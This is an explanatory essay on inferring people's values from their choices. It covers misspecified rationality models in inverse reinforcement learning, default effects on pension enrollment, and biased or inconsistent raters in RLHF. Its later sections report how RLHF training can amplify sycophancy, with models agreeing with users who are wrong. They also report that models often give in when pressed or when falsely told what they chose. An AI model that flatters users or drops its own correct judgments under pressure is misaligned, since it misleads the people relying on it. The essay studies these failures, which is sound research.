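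Here θ* is the person's true values and θ̃ is the observer's estimate of them, while π* is the person's true behavior and π̃ is the observer's model of it. The average on the right is over the situations the person encounters. The bound assumes that the correct model would have recovered θ* from the data, so it leaves out sampling error.

The squared error is at most proportional to the divergence, so the upper limit on the error is proportional to the square root of the divergence. To halve that limit, the observer has to reduce the divergence to a quarter of its value.

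We can check the bound on the cafeteria customer, where θ is the value of fruit over cake and is known to lie between −3 and 3. If the cake's position adds 0.2 to its appeal, the divergence is about 0.004. The bound then limits the error to 0.47, and the actual error is 0.2. If the position adds 3.2, the divergence is 0.89 and the limit is about 30, which is useless because the range of θ is only 6 wide. The bound is therefore informative only when the bias is small.

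Log-concavity can also fail in simple situations. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where going up is optimal if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. An observer who sees someone go up can't tell whether θ is low or high, and a slight error in the model could move the estimate from one range to the other.

Hong and colleagues also derived limits on the divergence for two particular biases. For a person who discounts by γ* when the observer assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

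2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. With two actions and rewards of at most 1, discount factors of 0.90 and 0.99 give a limit of 360, which is far too high to be informative. With 0.900 and 0.901 the limit is 0.4. The formula is therefore of little use for judging a realistic error in γ, but it does show that the divergence disappears as the error does. For false beliefs about what actions do, the limit is 2|A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)², where Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and assumed probabilities for any action. With γ = 0.9, even Δ = 0.01 gives a limit of 4.

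### What happened in the experiments

The experiments gave much better results than these formulas guarantee. Hong and colleagues first simulated people crossing an 8-by-4 grid toward a goal worth 3, with lava on the way and a nearer stopping point worth 1. On 30% of moves, the person went in a direction they hadn't chosen. The observer assumed noisy rationality and inferred only the value of the goal, from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some people underestimated how often moves went wrong, so they headed for the distant goal too readily. Others were too impatient and settled for the nearer stopping point. In all three layouts, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence, and small divergences produced small errors.

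The next tests used Lunar Lander with a landing pad whose horizontal position varied, and the observer had to infer that position. The pattern was the same for simulated pilots that misjudged the power of the engines and for those that had not finished learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people from their own research community playing the game. These players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the pooled recordings and treated its behavior as the true human behavior. They gave the observer models that blended near-optimal play with this imitation in different proportions. As the share of imitated human play rose, the estimated position of the pad became more accurate, and small errors in the model never produced a very bad estimate.

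This test is encouraging, but its design partly guarantees the result. The series of models ends at the exact behavior the observer is trying to explain, so the error has to disappear by the end. The test does show that there were no sudden jumps on the way. Real modelers don't know which direction leads to the truth, and a model that corrects one bias might make another worse. Pooling the ten players also removes differences between them, and the position of a landing pad is much simpler than what people want from their lives.

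### Why the conclusions differ

How much the observer already knows about the reward explains most of the disagreement. Suppose the commuter's observer knows that the bus ride is worth 0 and the walk is worth 2, and needs to infer only L, the value of leaving the café. The commuter values leaving at 3 and discounts at 0.99, so the bus beats the walk by 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.90 solves 0.90L − 2 = 0.97 and gets L = 3.3. The error is 10%, and it shrinks to zero as the assumed discount factor γ approaches the real one. The potential of 1,000 cannot distort this estimate because it would change the value of the ride, which the observer already knows.

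Hong and colleagues assume that only one value of θ fits the data best, and they treat ambiguity in the reward as separate from errors in the model. But the theorem about discount factors depends on that ambiguity. At one discount factor, choosing either of the commuter's two reward functions does no harm, but at another the two are opposites. Assuming a unique best fit removes the cause of this failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* objects that the uniqueness assumption is false in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity largely unexamined.

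The choice of distance measure also matters. If someone prefers fruit to cake by 0.01 and the observer infers a preference for cake by 0.01, the error in θ is only 0.02, but the STARC distance is 1. Neither measure is right for every purpose. The error in θ shows that little is at stake in this choice, while the STARC distance would matter for an assistant making the same choice a million times. Hong and colleagues measured error in θ partly because they couldn't bound the regret in an unknown new environment, where the dynamics might magnify a small disagreement. Skalse and Abate agree on this point.

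Skalse and Abate prove their theorems for the worst case, so one pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if the model works well for nearly all others. They also show how to weaken this requirement. Suppose the true reward function has a 95% chance of belonging to some set of plausible ones, the observer always chooses from that set, and the model is robust within it. The reward function the observer infers is then close to the true one with a probability of at least 95%. Excluding rewards like 900 for a bus ride from the set would prevent the commuter's problem, but the set would still have to include the commuter's true reward function.

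Hong and colleagues' results seem the better guide for a practical inference with a few well-understood unknowns and a small bias. Skalse and Abate's warning applies more strongly when the reward function is flexible, such as a large neural network, because the network could represent the commuter's preferences in either form.

### Wrong assumptions about the available options

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020), and Skalse and Abate cite their finding that it can sometimes be catastrophic.

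Suppose a shopper values each liter of milk at 4. The store has only half-liter and one-liter cartons, so with β = 1 the shopper takes the larger one 88% of the time. An observer who thinks the choice was between one liter and two believes the shopper took the smaller carton 88% of the time. The observer therefore infers a value of −2 per liter, and an assistant that relied on this inference would buy as little milk as possible. The shopper isn't biased, and the observer is right about the noise. The observer would make the same mistake if the store had two-liter cartons but the shopper hadn't noticed them.

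Some errors of this kind are harmless. If the observer doesn't know that the store also sells tiny cartons, the estimate stays the same, because in the noisy model the relative frequency of two options doesn't depend on a third.

### Checks before acting on an inferred reward

An observer can start with the decision that depends on the inference and ask how wrong the model would have to be to change that decision. For example, the table shows what the paper would be worth under different assumptions about the discount factor and belief of the student who waits 41% of the time. Accepting the colleague's help makes sense if the paper is worth at least 2.86.

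| Assumed belief about success after a week off | γ = 0.80 | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (the true chance) | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 40% | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 75% (what the student thinks) | 11.3 | 10.0 | 9.1 |

With γ = 0.90, the decision changes once the student believes the chance is above 37.5%, not far above the true 30%. Changing the discount factor has less effect because the observer has fixed the value of a free week at 1. The observer should therefore look into what the student believes before trying to measure their patience more precisely, although the table can't show which row is right.

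When a problem is too large for a table, the observer can simulate it. They choose a reward function, generate behavior from demonstrators with various plausible biases, run the usual inference on each, and act on each inferred reward. The biases that matter are those that cause high regret in the setting where the observer intends to use the reward. An observer who has recordings of people pursuing known goals can also use Hong and colleagues' method of blending the assumed model with one that imitates those people. If the inferred reward jumps as the blend changes, the estimate may depend on a narrow choice between two very different explanations.

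An observer can also use tasks with known goals to test Skalse and Abate's condition for the noisy model directly. The observer checks whether the best action is the person's most frequent one in each situation, rather than only on average. A person who usually acts well can still make the same mistake every time in one situation, and the inferred reward will then be wrong there.

Another check is to fit the reward several times, from different starting points and with slightly different discount factors and transition probabilities. The observer then compares the results under the conditions where the assistant will use them. To remove irrelevant differences first, the observer can pick any fixed policy, compute the value V of each state under it, and replace each reward by

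E[ R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The observer can scale the results to the same length and measure how far apart they are. For the commuter's two reward functions, the scaled numbers are identical at γ = 0.90 and opposite at 0.99. A disagreement like that shows that the data don't settle the question, so the observer needs to use other knowledge to set some of the rewards, such as the value of a bus ride.

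If plausible models still recommend different actions after these checks, the assistant shouldn't simply follow the best-fitting one. Skalse and Abate suggest combining the inference with other data, or using planning methods that allow for errors in the reward function. For example, the assistant could ask the student what chance of success they expected after a week off. An answer of 75% would change the estimate of the paper's worth from 2.5 to 10.

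## Adding evidence that separates values from mistakes

Asking the student how likely they thought they were to succeed helps because it adds a different kind of evidence than observing another late start would. Economists also get a different kind of evidence by changing a detail that shouldn't affect people's choices, such as which option is the default, and seeing whether they choose differently.

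### Choices that survive a change of framing

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, call such a feature an ancillary condition. It can affect what a person chooses, but someone choosing on that person's behalf would ignore it. Examples include the order of a menu and the moment when the person decides. Under their rule, x is better than y for a person if, whatever the ancillary condition, the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x over y and sometimes y over x, the rule leaves the two unranked.

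Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never go in a circle, so an adviser who follows them can't lead someone through a series of improvements back to the starting point. They also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice. Still, the rule can leave a lot undecided. In one of their examples, a shopper takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavor, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Perhaps the shopper doesn't really want jam, or perhaps thirty flavors are too many to think about. The rule leaves both taking the strawberry jam and taking nothing as possible best choices.

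The cafeteria customer usually takes cake when the cake is in front, and would usually take fruit if the fruit were there, so the rule can't rank the two. An observer can rank them by also assuming that being in front adds the same amount to the appeal of either dessert, without knowing that amount in advance. If it is 3.2, the log-odds of taking cake are 2.2 with the cake in front and −4.2 with the fruit in front. Their average, −1, is the customer's true preference.

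The rule can't detect a mistake that someone makes under every condition. If the addicted smoker smokes every morning no matter how the choice is presented, the rule ranks smoking above refraining. Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to exclude some choices as poor guides, such as those made in confusion, but the observer needs a reason that doesn't come from the choices themselves. When a person's earlier and later choices conflict, they likewise count both unless there is a reason to drop one.

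### Learning from people who ignore the default

Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires choices by the same person under several conditions, but most records show each person's choices under only one. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, worked out what we can still learn from such records.

Suppose an employer offers a pension plan to 200 new employees and enrolls 100 of them, picked at random, by default. Of those 100, 80 stay in the plan and 20 opt out. The other 100 have to opt in, and 40 do. Assume that a default never pushes anyone toward the opposite choice. Then the 40 who opted in would also have stayed in by default, and the 20 who opted out would never have opted in. Because the employer assigned the defaults at random, both groups should contain about the same mix of people.

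| How the employee chooses | Number in each 100 | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the plan under either default | 40 | The plan |
| Rejects the plan under either default | 20 | No plan |
| Goes along with the default | 40 | Unknown |

The last column is based on the assumption that people who choose the same thing under both defaults are choosing what they want. Of these 60 consistent choosers, 40 (67%) want the plan. Anywhere from none to all of the remaining 40 employees could want it, so the share of the whole workforce that wants the plan could be anything from 40% to 80%.

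The range is wider if some employees are contrarians. Suppose 20 in every 100 always do the opposite of the default, 60 go along with it, and 20 take the plan either way. The employer would still see 80 enroll under one default and 40 under the other, but would know the preferences of only the last 20. Unless the employer can assume there are no contrarians, the share that wants the plan could be anything from 20% to 100%.

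An employer choosing a default needs to know about the people this method leaves out, because the choice changes the result only for them, the 40 who go along with the default. Consistent choosers get what they want under either default, apart from the trouble of filling in a form.

In a 2018 version of their paper, Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American health care and insurance firm. When employees had to opt in, 49.1% joined the pension plan, and when they had to opt out, 85.9% stayed in. By the same arithmetic, 63.2% were consistent choosers, and 77.7% of those wanted the plan.

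The estimate of how many of the other employees wanted the plan depends on the assumed reason they went along with the default. If going along with the default was unrelated to wanting the plan, 77.7% of them wanted it too. If the two were unrelated among employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, the estimate is 70.9%. In a model where people go along with the default because too little is at stake for them to bother choosing, it is 56.1%. The first estimate is the least believable, because groups with more consistent choosers also had more people who wanted the plan. All three estimates are above half, which is some reason to prefer automatic enrollment at this firm.

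An observer can learn more about the people who go along with the default by making the decision easier. Suppose that with a simpler form, 70 of 100 employees stay in when they have to opt out, and 50 of 100 join when they have to opt in. Then 50 + 30 = 80 employees choose consistently, instead of 60. Of the 20 new consistent choosers, 10 want the plan, a smaller share than among the original 60. Between 50% and 70% of the whole workforce must therefore want the plan. This works only if the simpler form changes how people decide without changing what they want.

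None of this helps with a bias that has the same effect under both defaults. Some employees may give too little weight to their retirement and so reject the plan under either default. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method counts these employees as people who don't want a pension.

### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

An observer can also ask for a different kind of feedback. Someone who steers a robot badly may still be able to say which of two routes is better. The noisy model treats steering as a choice among all possible routes and comparing as a choice between two, but the person may be much noisier in one than in the other.

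Most earlier work used the same β for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, instead estimated β separately for each kind, using tasks where the person's reward was known. In their simulations, the observer learned more from demonstrations than from comparisons when people chose carefully, but more from comparisons when people's choices were very noisy. This was true even when β was the same for both.

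For example, suppose an observer wants to know whether someone prefers fruit or cake, and the dessert menu has 20 items. If the person chooses almost at random from the full menu, they will pick one of the other 18 items about 90% of the time, which gives no evidence about which of the two they prefer. Offering only fruit and cake always gives a relevant answer, even if it is unreliable. If the person chooses carefully and likes fruit and cake best, a choice from the full menu shows which of the two they prefer and also that they prefer it to everything else.

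Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone chooses an option that yields 2 less reward than the best one. Under the true reward function, that choice has a probability of at most 14% if β = 1, but at most about 1 in 22,000 if β = 5. An observer who assumes too high a β can therefore reject the true reward function after a single mistake. Underestimating β mostly makes the observer slower to reach a conclusion.

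Fitting β helped less when the errors were systematic. It reduced regret for simulated people who were myopic or considered only the most intense moments, but not for those who were too optimistic. An observer who knew the true bias often did much better than one who only fitted β.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested the approach on seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made the demonstrations hard to do well. Fitting β improved inferences from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the program selected which kind of feedback to collect. The study was tiny and made demonstrations hard on purpose, so it shows that the method can work but not how much it would help elsewhere. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends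 the same framework to six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections.

A second kind of feedback separates values from mistakes only if the mistake doesn't affect both kinds. Asking a driver to compare planned routes can correct for clumsy steering. But a driver who underestimates the danger of a shortcut may take it on the road and also choose it in the comparison.

### Biased raters and language models

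Companies use comparisons to teach language models what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that predict these picks, and further training pushes the language model toward high-scoring answers. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula:

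P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the noisily rational model with two options and β = 1. Anything that makes raters pick A more often, including a systematic error, therefore raises A's learned reward.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, can arise this way. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects the user 60% of the time. The reward model then scores agreement higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. In the idealized training that Shapira and colleagues analyze, each answer's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(k × reward), where k is the strength of the training. Strong training can therefore turn the raters' modest preference into near-constant agreement. A model that agreed 30% of the time beforehand would agree 39% of the time with k = 1, 76% with k =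 5 and 96% with k = 10.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases sycophancy when answers that agree with the user are overrepresented among high-reward answers, and they find that this happens on a fair number of benchmark prompts. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops the increase. Applying the penalty requires knowing that agreement is the error and recognizing when the user is wrong, and neither can be learned from the raters' choices.

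Length is another suspected bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that the rule "prefer the longer answer" matches 57.1% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, and 57.7% in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of model answers. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so these figures don't prove that people are making a mistake. Correcting for a suspected bias can also remove something people want. In another study the paper cites, two ways of removing the effect of length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where raters favored the longer answer.

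Reward models also make errors that most people don't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested these models on individual superficial features and found that their preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. The paper attributes this partly to training that magnifies small patterns in the data.

Raters often disagree with themselves too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. The median PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56.4% of their pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the median was 36.7%. Only 19.9% of all PRISM pairs had such a gap, so the PRISM median makes the problem look worse than it is. That median probably reflects raters who had very few pairs.

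These inconsistencies didn't cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and dropping the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive, but they leave open whether dropping the least consistent raters would produce a better reward model. Part of the pattern could arise because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

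Errors in the labels are easy to miss. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately swapped some of the labels in a set of human comparisons and trained reward models on them. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers for a small model, while a larger one took about 33%. But swapping 10% lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so someone who monitored only accuracy would probably not notice. Swapping the labels on the closest comparisons did far more damage than swapping the same number on easy ones.

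Developers often check the quality of ratings by seeing whether raters agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may make the same errors, which agreement can't reveal. For example, agreement will be high if the raters are all tired and all prefer the answer that is easier to skim.

### Asking what counts as a mistake

Someone still has to decide which of the raters' habits are mistakes. People agree about many cases, and language models have learned from much writing about human error, so an observer could ask a model to identify them instead of writing out the rules. The method that lowers β for biased-looking ratings already does this, and it worked only for the biases its judge could detect.

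A judge that expects people to be more rational than they are will find too few mistakes. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict people's choices between gambles, using 9,831 problems that people had answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's choices than its predictions for people had been.

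Liu and colleagues also tested how models infer preferences. In an earlier experiment, people had ranked 47 choices between sets of candies by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. But the human ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the predictions of a rational model, so people, too, interpret one another's choices as if the chooser were rational.

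A language model can therefore predict very well what people would infer about someone and still be wrong about what that person wants. A person or a model might attribute the cafeteria customer's cake habit to a taste for cake. The experiment doesn't show how often such inferences are wrong, because it compared them only with one another and with a rational model, not with anyone's real tastes.

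The models in that study date from 2024, and tests of newer ones give a mixed picture:

- *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had models stand in for participants in business experiments. They showed the same biases as people but on average came closer to the optimal decision.
- *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximize expected gains unless their instructions specify something else.
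- Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models answer questions about preferences more like people do, but often answer questions about beliefs rationally.
- *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review, reports that models are easier to nudge than people are.

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (September 2026), Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov gave 12 models choices between a standard product and a premium one. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt described a treat or an upgrade as when it described a routine purchase. People show the same tendency, and a theory of human choice predicts that they care more about quality and less about price when buying a treat or an upgrade. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type that the researchers could analyze showed both changes. So a model can make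 the same choice as a person for a different reason, which is a problem if the model is used to explain the person's choice. However, the study compared the models with the theory's predictions, not with people answering the same questions.

Most of these studies tested how models choose or how well they imitate people. Good results on those tasks don't guarantee that a model can recognize someone else's mistake. *Cross-Centaur* (October 2026) still calls it an open question whether language models can faithfully stand in for people.

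Models can also give up their own judgments too easily. Wu had 15 models pick the better of two answers, then told each one that it had picked the other. Nine of them almost always objected. But DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false report 51.7% of the time when its first reply contained only the choice, compared with 1.5% when the reply also included reasoning. When a user openly pressed the models to change their minds, the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time. An observer who asks a model whether someone made a mistake should therefore avoid hinting at the answer.

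It also makes sense to test a judge, human or machine, on cases where other evidence has already established the mistake, such as tasks with a known goal or a choice between two identical yogurts. A good score on these cases is little evidence of how well the judge handles cases like smoking, where people disagree about what the mistake is. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) adds that a choice that looks poor now may later prove wise.

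### Preferences that form when someone asks

All of these methods assume that people have preferences before anyone asks about them. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option a higher rating. When choices and ratings conflict like this, it isn't clear that either reveals a preference the person already had.

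Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec made a related argument in 2003. In the experiment with social security numbers, an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay, but once that number was fixed, each person's choices were consistent with one another. Ariely and colleagues called this coherent arbitrariness and took it as evidence against inferring preferences from choices. An observer who saw only one set of choices would find a reward function that fit them well, and would have no reason to suspect that another number would have produced a different one.

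Wu found something similar among raters. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices, but on some trials the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to object in 91% of 200 such trials. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet. This is striking evidence that people can defend a choice they didn't make, but weaker evidence that their original choices were arbitrary. They may have chosen for good reasons and then forgotten them, and some of the explanations matched the answer the person had really chosen.

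Bernheim and Rangel reply that an observer doesn't need to find a hidden value. Suppose the most someone would pay for a bottle of wine varies from $10 to $30, depending on an irrelevant number they have just seen. They would buy it at $8 and refuse it at $35 whatever the number was, so a helper can safely act on those two preferences. At $20 their choice depends on the number, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't rank buying against refusing. This undecided range narrows as the number's effect weakens, and if the number has no effect, the rule agrees with standard economics. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends this approach by arguing that claims about people's underlying objectives may be impossible to verify.

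This seems a good answer for someone deciding whether to buy the wine at $8, but it has limits. The range reflects only the numbers someone has tried, and a more extreme number might widen it. The rule is also least helpful where people's choices are easiest to influence, which may be where they most want help.

Another reply is that an unstable preference can still contain information. If a rater picks answer A in 75% of contexts, a model that allows for noise can treat that as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the rater is weighing real, conflicting considerations. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. But another person rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100, and averaging those scores would not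 reveal a value.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which a rater had given clearly different scores to identical content. They put 14 in the first group and 25 in the second, where the rater probably had no preference. The sample is small, and sorting it required judging what a rater could plausibly care about. The distinction is still useful, because asking the first rater whether balance or directness matters more could improve the data, while asking the second to rate more greetings would not.

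The 40 employees who accept the pension default could belong to either group. Goldin and Reck note that if people who choose inconsistently have no preferences that matter, as some psychologists have argued, the analysis can stop at the finding that 67% of consistent choosers want the plan. If these employees care about retirement but haven't thought about it, the employer could require everyone to make an active choice, but their answers might then depend on whether the form mentions retirement income or this month's pay.
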